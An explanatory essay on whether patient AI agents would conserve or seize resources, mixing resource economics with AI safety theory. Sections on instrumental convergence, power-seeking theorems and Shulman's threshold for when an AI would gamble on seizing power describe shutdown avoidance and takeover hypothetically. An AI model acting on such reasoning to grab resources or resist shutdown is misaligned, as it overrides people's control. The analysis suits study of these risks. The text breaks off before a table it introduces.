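# Do patient AI agents conserve resources or race to seize them?

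## What patience means, and three things an agent can do with a resource

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. A patient agent values a benefit far in the future almost as much as the same benefit today. Some researchers worry about what a very patient AI system would do with limited resources such as land, fuel, metals and computing power. There are two opposing intuitions about this.

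On one view, a patient agent saves plenty of resources for next century because it cares about that century's needs nearly as much as this year's. Economists have worked on formal versions of this idea since the 1930s, beginning with Hotelling's rule, which describes how an owner times the sale of an exhaustible resource.

On the other view, a patient agent seizes resources. A resource secured today can bring benefits in every later year, and an agent that values all those years has more to gain by securing it. In AI safety, this view usually comes with the instrumental convergence thesis, which claims that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, including resources. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a similar result about shutdown. Under his conditions, agents will accept losses early on to influence whether anyone presses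 their shutdown button later, and more patient agents will accept greater losses.

Both intuitions start from the same fact about the agent. They picture it doing different things, though, and in different surroundings.

### The discount factor and the discount rate

Utility measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. The discount factor, β, is the weight an agent gives today to a unit of utility one period later. With yearly periods, a unit t years away has weight βᵗ. The discount rate, r, expresses the same preference as a yearly percentage, with β = 1/(1+r). A patient agent has a low r and therefore a β close to 1.

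| Discount rate r | Discount factor β | A unit 10 years away | 100 years away | 1,000 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9524 | 0.61 | 0.0076 | 6.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 1% | 0.9901 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.000048 |
| 0.1% | 0.9990 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Agents with discount rates of 1% and 0.1% give similar weight to a unit received a decade from now, but the more patient one gives nearly eight thousand times as much weight to a unit received in a millennium. Patience also raises the present value of a lasting resource, which is much of the basis for the intuition that patient agents grab resources. One unit a year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1−β) today, which comes to 21 units at a rate of 5%, 101 at 1% and 1,001 at 0.1%.

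*Comparative Patience* (2024) discusses a test for comparing patience without numbers. If Alice is more patient than Bob, she prefers a later prize to an earlier one whenever he does.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses the same β but often for another reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a β below 1 keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite and guarantees that standard solution methods converge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists treat β as a fact about what someone prefers, whereas in machine learning it is often a setting the programmer tunes. So the β in a training script is weak evidence about how the finished system weighs the future.

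### Patience is not foresight

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent can work out the consequences of its actions. A chess program that searches eight moves deep has a horizon of eight moves, however much weight it puts on winning later. Being able to model the next century in detail doesn't make an agent care about it, and an agent that cares about the year 3000 as much as about tomorrow may have no idea how to affect it.

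β also sets a horizon, which is easy to confuse with the planning horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an "effective horizon" as the stretch of time that holds all but a small share of the total weight. If that share is 1%, the effective horizon is 95 years at r = 5%, 463 years at 1% and 4,608 years at 0.1%. This measures how far ahead the agent cares about, which is separate from how far ahead it can plan. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conflates the two. In one of its examples, a path gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, so its value is 50β − 50β². The program takes this path at middling values of β and avoids it when β is very low or very high. The paper attributes such switches to the "effective planning horizon", but the program considers all three rewards at every β, and only their weights change.

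In experiments on language models, a low discount rate did not always come with sensible choices about deadlines. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates three to eight times below those of human controls, so the models were patient by that measure. But the team also offered one small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, and the order of the options affected its choice far more than the amounts did. Several frontier models, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose sensibly in 95 to 100% of cases.

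A single β may not describe such systems at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time preference was unstable from one context to another. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered AI models a choice between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, and most models' choices did not vary with delay and reward in the regular way that discounting requires. The models used in resource economics assume a β, so their conclusions apply to an AI agent only to the extent that it chooses as if it had one.

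### The chance of not being there

People also discount the future because they may not live to see it. In 1834 the economist John Rae wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", a line that *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes. The paper uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for preferring utility sooner for its own sake. Patience, as defined by r, is about time preference.

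Mathematically, survival risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If an agent has an r of 0.1% but faces a 2% chance each year of losing everything it has saved, a unit next year is worth 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.979, as if r were 2.1%. The value of a unit a century away falls from 0.90 to 0.12. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives survival risk as one justification for a constant β, alongside mathematical simplicity. In that justification, the agent dies with probability 1−β at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. But an agent whose goal is that a forest should still stand in 500 years has reason to care about the forest after its own shutdown, so its death matters only to the extent that the forest needs it.

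In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare discounting across biology, economics and machine learning. They regard the risk of never collecting a reward as the most important source of discounting. They also show that behaviour alone is a poor guide to patience, because a reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on choice as a higher discount rate. For example, food spoils and money does not, so an animal or a person should seem more impatient about food even with the same discount rate r.

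Still, hazard and time preference should have separate symbols, because an agent can often reduce a hazard by building a fence, keeping a backup or driving off a rival. These actions don't change its time preference, which is part of what it wants.

HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) separates impatience from other reasons for discounting. It sets the rate for judging British public projects at 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for the expectation that people will be richer. Only the 0.5%, a seventh of the total, is impatience in the sense of r.

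### Plans that hold and plans that unravel

With a constant β, a plan made today still looks best tomorrow if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time consistency. Many people lack it. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also $100 now to $110 tomorrow, so when the thirtieth day comes they may drop the plan to wait. A discount rate that falls with delay, known as hyperbolic discounting, produces this pattern, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reproduced the resulting procrastination in an artificial agent. Lattimore and Hutter give a starker example, in which a reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it, which it can do only once. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a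 constant β eventually collects. By their formula, it waits 3 steps at r = 5%, 9 steps at 1% and 30 at 0.1%. Endless waiting can therefore be a symptom of a short horizon rather than great patience. Most models of resource use assume a constant β, which rules out such changes of plan.

### What an extra unit is worth

How an agent spreads its use of a resource over time depends on a second number, the elasticity of marginal utility, α. It measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as use rises. In the standard form, an agent already using x units in a period values one more at x to the power −α. If α is 0, every unit has the same value. If α is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling use halves the value of the next unit. If α is 2, doubling use cuts that value to a quarter.

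A household that heats with wood gets diminishing returns from it. The first tonne of the winter keeps the pipes from freezing, and the tenth warms a spare room. A program whose only goal is to make as many steel bolts as possible, each from the same amount of steel, gets constant returns from steel. Its billionth bolt counts as much toward that goal as its first, so its α is 0.

Diminishing returns and impatience work against each other. Frederick and colleagues write that falling marginal utility gives a person reason to spread consumption over time, while a positive discount rate gives a reason to concentrate it in the present. Without diminishing returns, the reason to spread consumption disappears. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent without diminishing returns (α = 0) does best by cashing in all its units on a single date, while an agent with diminishing returns does best by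 cashing them in gradually. The best single date depends on more than r.

There are estimates of α for people. HM Treasury uses an α of 1 and expects consumption per head to grow by 2% a year, which gives the 2% for being richer. It leaves that part out for health, because it holds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, and so discounts health at only 1.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range of α for the United Kingdom at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. They also recommended a standard rate of 3%, and the American broadcaster WDEZ reported that the Treasury would cut its rate to that level. We can't infer an artificial agent's α from these estimates, because it depends on whatever goal the agent ends up with. A goal like the bolt-maker's is at least easy to write down.

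### Fencing, felling and burning

An agent claims a forest when it gains secure control of it, for example by putting up a fence that keeps others out. It extracts from the forest when it takes units out, for example by felling trees. It uses those units when it consumes them for a goal, such as burning the logs for heat.

An owner may claim a wood, fell its trees and burn the timber in a single week, but these are separate acts. Someone can fence off trees for a century without cutting any, a poacher fells trees without any claim to them, and cut logs can sit unburnt in a shed for years. A claim can pass to someone else with every tree still standing, whereas felling leaves timber that lasts for a while, and burning destroys the timber.

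The study of property rights has a finer version of this distinction. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, separate five rights over a shared resource: to enter it, to withdraw products from it, to manage how others use it, to exclude people from it, and to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. Holders of salmon permits in Alaska could enter and withdraw, but had no say over who else received a permit. At Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, a fishing crew that had chosen a spot kept it for the season. Even if the crew took up its net and moved away, no other crew could fish there without its permission. That is a claim with no extraction going on. But the same crews could not stop newcomers from entering the fishing grounds, so each crew's hold on its spot was firmer than the group's hold on the fishery. (Schlager and Ostrom call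 such people "claimants", a narrower sense than the ordinary one of anyone who claims a stock or tries to.)

"The agent acquires resources" could describe any of these acts. A mining company that acquires resources might be buying the rights to a deposit, digging up the ore or turning it into bolts. An AI system might be taking control of a data centre or running calculations in it. Extracting processor time and using it are the same event, because nobody can store an unused hour of it, but years can pass between extracting uranium or timber and using it.

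The first intuition describes an agent that is slow to use a resource, and the second describes one that is quick to claim it. A single agent could do both with the same forest by fencing it today and leaving the trees alone for centuries. Evidence that patient agents extract slowly therefore doesn't show whether they claim early.

### What varies in the surroundings

Even when the act is specified, r and α do not determine what the agent will do, because much depends on how many others can reach the stock. If an agent is the sole owner of a forest, the trees it leaves today will still be there tomorrow. In a common pool, where several agents can draw on a stock and none can exclude the rest, another agent may fell them first.

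Possession can also be more or less secure. A fence may hold forever, fail with some probability each year, or hold only while its owner pays guards. Taking has costs too, which can rise as the easy trees run out or as rivals spend money to get there first. Some stocks shrink even when nobody touches them. Logs rot in a shed, for example, and the decay rate, δ, is the share of a stock lost this way each period. Decay is a property of the logs, so a perfectly patient owner loses them just as fast as an impatient one, although δ can affect a calculation much as a survival risk or a higher r does.

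## The argument that patient AI agents will acquire resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will want more of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Applied to patient agents, the argument has three premises: more resources help with almost any goal, their benefits last, and a patient agent values later benefits almost as much as immediate ones.

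### The three premises

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the first premise with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that even an agent that cares only about the digital world has a reason to acquire matter and energy, because they can provide it with more hardware.

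An agent with a small goal may still have a use for more resources. In the notes to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. He adds the condition that the agent loses nothing it values by acquiring those resources. The argument depends heavily on this condition. If each round of checks halves the remaining doubt, the eleventh round is worth about a thousandth as much as the first, so even a very small loss would be enough to end the checking.

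On the second premise, Omohundro argues that acquiring resources quickly lets an agent use them for longer and stop others from using them. He does not mention discounting, but longer use matters only to an agent that gives some weight to later years. Bostrom is more explicit about time. His argument that agents will try to stay in existence starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and he notes that a very high discount rate would discourage even an all-powerful agent from investing in new technology.

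Patience affects Omohundro's two reasons for acquiring resources quickly differently. A field that yields one unit of utility a year forever is worth 21 units to an agent with a discount rate of 5% and 1,001 to one with a rate of 0.1%. If the field is free, an agent that waits a year to acquire it loses exactly one unit, the harvest it misses, since 1/(1−β) − β/(1−β) = 1, where β is the agent's discount factor. That is almost 5% of the field's value to the first agent and only 0.1% to the second. If the field instead has a price of 500 units that will fall by 1% next year, the patient agent does better to wait.

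So longer use gives a patient agent a strong reason to own the field but little reason to hurry. A rival gives it more reason to hurry, because an agent that waits might lose all 1,001 units instead of one.

### Bostrom's probes

Bostrom also considers whether discounting would eventually stop an agent from expanding through space. Exponential discounting reduces the value of future resources by a constant percentage each year. The speed of light limits the agent's resources to polynomial growth, meaning growth no faster than some fixed power of time, such as its cube. It might therefore seem that discounting must eventually outweigh this growth, and that after some date further probes would not be worth sending.

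Bostrom argues in note 17 that there is no date after which an agent that discounts the future would stop finding expansion worthwhile. Discounting makes the gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now worth almost nothing today, but it does the same to the resources spent launching it.

Suppose a probe costs C when it leaves and yields G after a delay of T years, both measured in utility. For a launch s years from now, the value today is

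βˢ(βᵀG − C).

The launch date affects only the factor βˢ, which is always positive, so the launch is worth making at any date if βᵀG exceeds C and at no date otherwise. Bostrom says that the cost and the gain shrink by the same factor "modulo a constant factor". That constant is βᵀ, and patience affects the decision only through it, by determining how much the delay between cost and gain reduces the gain's value.

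| β | Value today of a unit 100 years away | G needed for each unit of C, if T = 100 years | Longest worthwhile delay, if G is 1,000 times C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 169 | 134 years |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 687 years |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 6,904 years |

If a probe took a century to return any resources, an agent with a β of 0.99 would accept a return of three times the resources used to send it, but an agent with a β of 0.95 would turn down even a hundred times.

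The argument in Note 17 applies best to an agent that can use resources where it finds them. It can launch each probe from the edge of its territory, using material it recently gathered there, so T is the length of one hop and stays about the same as the territory grows. For an agent that needs steel delivered to a factory at home, T rises with distance. That agent stops expanding when T passes the limit in the last column, unless the gains grow too.

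Bostrom's conclusion holds despite diminishing returns, at least until the agent has all it can use or reaches the physical limits on expansion. A richer agent gets less from each extra unit of resources, but it also gives up less when it spends a unit on a probe, so diminishing returns alone do not set a stopping date. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility (α = 1), uses a fixed share of its resources each year, and has resources that grow as the cube of time. If it launches a probe in year 1,000 and the gain arrives 100 years later, the agent will be a third richer by then, so the probe must return a third more material to be worthwhile. For a launch in year one million with the same delay, the probe must return only 0.03% more.

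The formula compares launching with never launching, so it doesn't determine whether to launch now or next year. Waiting a year multiplies a launch's net value by β, so waiting is better if improved probes would raise that net value by more than r a year. With a discount rate of 0.1%, an improvement of 0.2% a year is enough to justify waiting. With a discount rate of 5%, the agent would launch immediately despite the same improvement. Patience makes more launches worthwhile, but it can also delay them if there are no rivals or disappearing targets.

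### Patience in the power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom made verbal arguments, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about a simplified version of the problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy, which maximises its discounted sum of rewards. In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a larger room on the right, or shut down permanently. They asked which move would be optimal for most reward functions.

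"Most" has a technical meaning here. If the rewards in any assignment of rewards to states are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the right-hand room over the left-hand one as the reverse. The same is true of either room compared with shutdown. This is because the larger room contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, plus something extra.

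A simpler tree makes it possible to calculate the effect of β. An agent either shuts down, and then gets the same reward at every step forever, or stays on. If it stays on, it passes through k waiting states and then chooses the better of two final states, where it remains. We draw every reward at random between 0 and 1. The waiting states have an average reward of 1/2 and together carry a weight of 1−βᵏ. The better of two random draws averages 2/3 and carries the remaining weight, βᵏ. Because a random shutdown reward falls below any value x between 0 and 1 with probability x, staying on is better with probability

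1/2 + βᵏ/6.

With one waiting state, this is 50% for an agent that cares only about the next step, 65.8% at a β of 0.95 and 66.5% at 0.99. With a hundred waiting states, it is 50.1% at 0.95, 56.1% at 0.99 and 65.1% at 0.999. The factor βᵏ plays the same role here as βᵀ did for the probes. Agents with very different discount rates behave almost alike when the options are close, but only the patient agent has much reason to stay on for options that are far off.

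The number of options matters too. With nine final states instead of two and one waiting state, the probability at a β of 0.99 rises to 90%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a related result, that a greater share of possible settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. It also extends the theory to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

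*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains that the first theorems in this line of work applied only to agents that do not discount future rewards. Later theorems cover every discount factor. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents maximising their average reward, the limit of perfect patience, tend to head for larger sets of final states. So the theorems support the view that farsighted optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, in the sense of "most" given above. However, the model behind the theorems includes no resources such as timber or fuel, and no other agents that might want them.

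### Keeping options and accumulating resources

The step from keeping options open to acquiring resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues, in a passage quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), extrapolate from their results to suggest that when β is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that they offer little argument for this. Keeping options open need not mean taking as much as possible. Disempowering humanity, for example, might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with, a point Thorstad takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.

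Claiming a resource is different from extracting or using it. An agent that wants to keep its options open has some reason to claim a forest, because a rival might otherwise cut it down. It also has a reason not to burn the wood, because standing trees can later become planks, fuel or charcoal. If the theorems apply to resources at all, they suggest that such an agent would claim resources early and use them late.

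Thorstad also attacks the counting behind the theorems. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about counting sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, the same theorem implies that most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If one accepts this, the engineers have an easy fix for the danger. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then it is hard to see why the number of states should matter for shutdown either.

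Defenders of the theorems might say that an agent with an unusual preference for being shut down has it only by luck, because most shuffles of its rewards would remove it. Thorstad replies with the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make the person a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one, because upbringing doesn't pick values by shuffling them, and neither does AI training.

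This seems right as an objection to counting reward functions. It is weaker against Bostrom's original argument, which needs only that the agent has a goal for the future and could help achieve it if it still existed. Thorstad separately replies to that argument that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Whether an AI agent has similar scruples depends on its goals, which can't be inferred from its patience or the usefulness of money.

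In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the original idea. He describes a position by its set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about from that position. He then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose, assuming little about how the goals arise.

An agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. If the extra lotteries expand the set in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would take some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could expand an agent's options in this way. He calls the link to resources "a bit more tenuous" than the links to survival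 and information, since no real resource helps with every goal.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such agents will favour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

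β does not appear in this framework. The agent ranks final outcomes, and any patience it has is already part of that ranking.

### When an agent would gamble on seizure

Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. He expects the results to predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

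Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had made a similar point about AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of succeeding. Such a system is less likely to succeed, so it has less reason to fight rather than cooperate. He argues that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the agent values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression.

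In symbols, call these values K, S and F, and let p be the chance that a seizure succeeds. The agent gambles if pS + (1−p)F exceeds K, or

p > (K − F)/(S − F).

Suppose cooperation gives the agent 1% of the world's resources, success gives it everything and failure gives it nothing. An agent that values every unit equally (α = 0), such as the bolt-maker, gambles whenever its chance of success is above 1%. With moderately diminishing returns (α = 0.5), utility is proportional to the square root of resources, so the 1% share is worth a tenth as much as the whole and the agent gambles only when its chance is above 10%. An agent that wants no more than its 1% never gambles. This is why Shulman suggests that, if reliably safe systems prove infeasible, developers might build ones whose demands they can satisfy with few resources. He also suggests credible commitments that would narrow the gap between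 what a system gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

Patience has a much smaller effect here than the shape of the agent's goal. If cooperation and victory would each bring benefits every year from now on, a higher β raises both values in proportion and doesn't change the choice. Patience matters when the benefits come at different times. If a successful seizure brings nothing for its first ten years, the 10% threshold rises to 17% at a β of 0.95 but only to 11% at 0.99, so the more patient agent is somewhat readier to fight.

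### An agent that does not trust its later self

All of these calculations assume a constant β. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) instead considers an advanced AI agent with hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, the agent prefers 30 units on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes it takes the 16. An agent that foresees this on Monday has a conflict of interest with its later self.

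It could rewrite its preferences so that the later self keeps to Monday's weights, or it could restrict what that self can do. In a forest, for example, it might put a time lock on the gate, which would be an early claim against itself. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might even reduce its later self's intelligence and resources. This conflicts with the first premise of the resource argument, because the agent would have a reason to leave itself with less.

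They also describe a case that points the other way, in which an agent whose abilities are growing explosively might put off repairing its preferences so that it can seize resources first, because the expansion of the universe puts more of them permanently out of reach every nanosecond. An agent with a constant β would have the same reason to hurry.

Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent whose utility function emerges unpredictably will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting produce time inconsistency. The objection to the shuffled-rewards argument applies here too. The fact that most possible discount functions are inconsistent is only weak evidence about which ones training would produce.

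### Predictions to check against the economics

"A patient AI agent will acquire resources" could mean any of the following, and an economic model can support one of them while contradicting another:

- The lower an agent's discount rate, the more it will pay to claim a stock that lasts.
- It will also make the claim earlier, even if no rival can reach the stock and the stock does not shrink. (The free field gives it little reason to hurry, and the falling price gives it a reason to wait.)
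- If rivals can reach the stock, greater patience makes the agent claim it sooner, or extract from it faster.
- A patient agent is readier to fight for a stock than an impatient one.
- Once its claim is secure, a patient agent extracts and uses the stock quickly.

The last of these is the easiest to isolate, because it involves only one agent and one stock.

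## A single owner: why patience usually slows depletion, and when it does not

Suppose an agent already holds a stock that nobody else can reach. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how such an owner should spread extraction over time. He was partly responding to a conservation movement that wanted mines and other exhaustible resources regulated, according to Gaudet's *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling* (2007). The *Economic Journal* had rejected his paper as too mathematically difficult, and economists paid it little attention until the 1970s.

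### Hotelling's rule

A resource in the ground, such as oil, is an asset that earns no income while it stays there. Unlike the owner of a rented building, its owner gains from holding it only if it becomes more valuable.

Let π be the net value of a barrel, meaning its price p minus the cost c of extracting it. An owner who extracts the barrel today and invests the proceeds at a rate r has (1+r)π next year. An owner who leaves it in the ground has next year's net value instead. The owner is willing to extract some barrels and leave others only if the two are equal:

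πₜ₊₁ = (1+r)πₜ.

This is Hotelling's rule. If owners expected net value to rise more slowly than r, they would extract more now. That would lower today's price and leave less oil for later, raising later prices until the rule held again.

The rule applies to net value, so the market price can rise much more slowly. If a barrel sells for $100, costs $80 to extract and r is 5%, its net value rises from $20 to $21 in a year and its price from $100 to $101. If better technology cuts extraction costs by 2% a year, the price falls by 0.6% a year at first in Gaudet's version of the formula.

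If the owner can borrow and lend freely, r is the market interest rate, and the owner's patience has no effect on when it extracts. Suppose investments pay 4% a year and the price of oil is rising 2% a year. Even an owner with a discount rate of 0.1% does better to sell the oil and invest the money, though it will spend that money later than an impatient owner would. The owner's own discount rate determines when it extracts if the owner has nowhere else to invest the proceeds, or is so large that it effectively sets the interest rate. The rest of this section is about an owner in one of these two positions.

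The rule describes real markets poorly. Gaudet looked at American prices for seven minerals and three fossil fuels, in most cases from the late nineteenth century to 2004. The average yearly price change was not significantly different from zero for any of the ten. Gaudet doesn't think this refutes the rule, because holding a resource can bring returns besides a rising price. For example, miners usually take the cheapest ore first, so leaving a tonne in place keeps later costs down. Krautkraemer (1998), in *Nonrenewable Resource Scarcity*, also found that the data often don't fit the rule, and listed exploration, ore quality, technical progress and capital investment among the factors it omits. The rule works better as an account of what a rational owner would do in a simple setting.

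### A fixed stock that costs nothing to extract

The simplest setting is the cake-eating problem, which QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* solves step by step. An agent has a stock of size S that never grows or shrinks by itself. Extraction is free and the agent uses each unit as it extracts it, so it only has to decide how much to use in each period.

As before, an agent that already uses x units in a period values one more at x^(−α). Imagine moving a tiny amount of use from this period to the next. The agent loses xₜ^(−α) now and gains xₜ₊₁^(−α) later, which it weights by β. If either were larger, the agent could improve its plan by moving some use one way or the other. So in the best plan they are equal, which gives

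xₜ₊₁ = β^(1/α) xₜ.

Use therefore shrinks by the same proportion every period. Adding up all future use gives x₀/(1 − β^(1/α)), and this must equal S, so the agent starts by using

x₀ = (1 − β^(1/α)) S

and then uses the same share of whatever remains in each later period. The value of an extra unit rises by a factor of 1/β, or 1+r, each period, so this is Hotelling's rule again without a market.

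| α | Share used each period, β = 0.9 | Share used each period, β = 0.99 | Periods until half is gone, β = 0.9 | Periods until half is gone, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 6.6 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 2% | 3.3 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 4% | 1.6 | 17 |

For every α in the table, the more patient agent uses the stock about a tenth as fast as the less patient one. This formalizes the intuition that patient agents conserve resources.

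But we can't predict how fast an agent will use a stock from its discount rate alone, because α matters as much as patience does. When r is small, the agent uses a share of roughly r/α each period, so dividing α by ten speeds up use about as much as multiplying the discount rate by ten. An agent with a β of 0.99 and an α of 0.1 uses 9.6% of the stock each period, almost the same as an agent with a β of 0.9 and logarithmic utility.

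The same solution gives the value of owning the stock. With an α of 0.5, following the best plan is worth 2.3 times as much as using everything immediately if β is 0.9, and 7.1 times as much if β is 0.99. So a more patient agent of this kind would give up more to claim the stock, and would then use it more slowly.

### Goals with constant returns

As α approaches 0, the share used in the first period approaches 100%. An agent with an α of 0, such as the bolt-maker, gets one unit of value from a unit of steel used today and β from the same unit used next year. It should therefore use everything today whenever β is below 1, even if β is 0.999999.

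It also means that patience does not make the stock more valuable to this agent. A fixed pile of steel is worth one unit of value per unit of steel whatever β is, because the agent uses all of it immediately. The field with a yearly harvest, by contrast, was worth far more to a patient agent. The argument that patient agents value resources more holds only if the resource keeps yielding or the goal has diminishing returns.

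A patient agent has only a very weak preference for immediate use, though. Suppose the bolt-maker's factory would take 100 years to use up its steel. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the agent gets 95% of the value of using all the steel today. Doubling the factory's speed would raise this to about 98%, so the agent would give up less than 3% of its steel for the change. At a discount rate of 5%, doubling the speed would raise the figure from 21% to 38%, so the faster factory would be worth far more to the agent.

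As with Bostrom's probes, even a small yearly improvement can make a patient agent wait. If better designs let the factory make 1% more bolts from each tonne every year, the agent with a discount rate of 0.1% will leave the steel alone until the designs stop improving that fast. So greater patience can delay use even with constant returns, but only if the steel becomes more productive over time.

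### Perfect patience

If β is exactly 1, the formula sets the share used each period to 1 − 1 = 0. The agent would never use anything, which is the worst plan available.

Suppose the agent has 100 units and gets a yearly benefit equal to the square root of what it uses that year. If it uses everything in one year, its total benefit is 10. Using one unit a year for 100 years gives a total of 100, and using a hundredth of a unit a year for 10,000 years gives 1,000. The agent can improve any plan by spreading use more thinly, and the limit of that process is using nothing. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, explain that a sole user has exactly one best plan if β is below 1 and none if β equals 1, citing the economist David Gale's 1967 work. They also show that the problem can disappear when several users share the stock.

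With constant returns and a β of 1, all dates are equally good for using the resource, so the agent's goal doesn't determine when to use it.

A tiny amount of discounting avoids the paradox. An agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 0.1% uses 0.1% of what remains each year, so it takes 693 years to use half the stock. If designers set β to exactly 1 to make an agent treat all times equally, its problem may have no solution, and its behavior would then depend on how its program handled that.

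### Patience makes capital cheaper

So far, the discount rate has affected only how much weight the agent gives to later use. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, objected that it also affects the cost of capital, so low discount rates do not always lead to conservation.

A mine needs shafts and machinery, and a substitute for the mineral needs factories. Building them uses up goods that the owner could have enjoyed sooner. If a factory costs K and lasts indefinitely, the delay costs the owner rK a year. A lower r reduces this cost. Extraction becomes cheaper, so it pays to extract more. The substitute also becomes cheaper, so the owner has less reason to save the resource, since each unit saved only replaces a unit of cheap substitute later.

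A numerical example shows how the second effect can outweigh the usual one. Suppose the owner uses 100 − p units a year when an extra unit is worth p to it, and extraction is free. An unlimited substitute costs b + rK per unit, where b = 20 is the running cost, r is the discount rate, and K = 400 is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The substitute then costs 60 per unit at a discount rate of 10% and 40 at 5%.

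Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, derive the best plan for a case like this. The owner uses only the resource at first. Its value rises at rate r and reaches the cost of the substitute, b + rK, just as the stock runs out. If that takes T years, the value starts at (b + rK)e^(−rT).

If the stock is very small, T is close to zero and the starting value is just below the cost of the substitute. The owner therefore starts by extracting about 40 units a year at a discount rate of 10% and about 60 at 5%, so halving the discount rate makes initial extraction about 50% faster.

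With a stock of 1,000 units, T is about 14 years at either discount rate, which leaves more time for discounting to matter. Lowering the rate from 10% to 5% raises the starting value from 14 to 20 and reduces initial extraction from 86 to 80, so the usual effect is larger here. The two effects balance at a stock of about 410 units.

The last two columns of the table below add the first effect, on the assumption that extraction also needs capital of 100 for each unit of yearly output. That capital costs 10 per unit of output at a discount rate of 10% and 5 at 5%.

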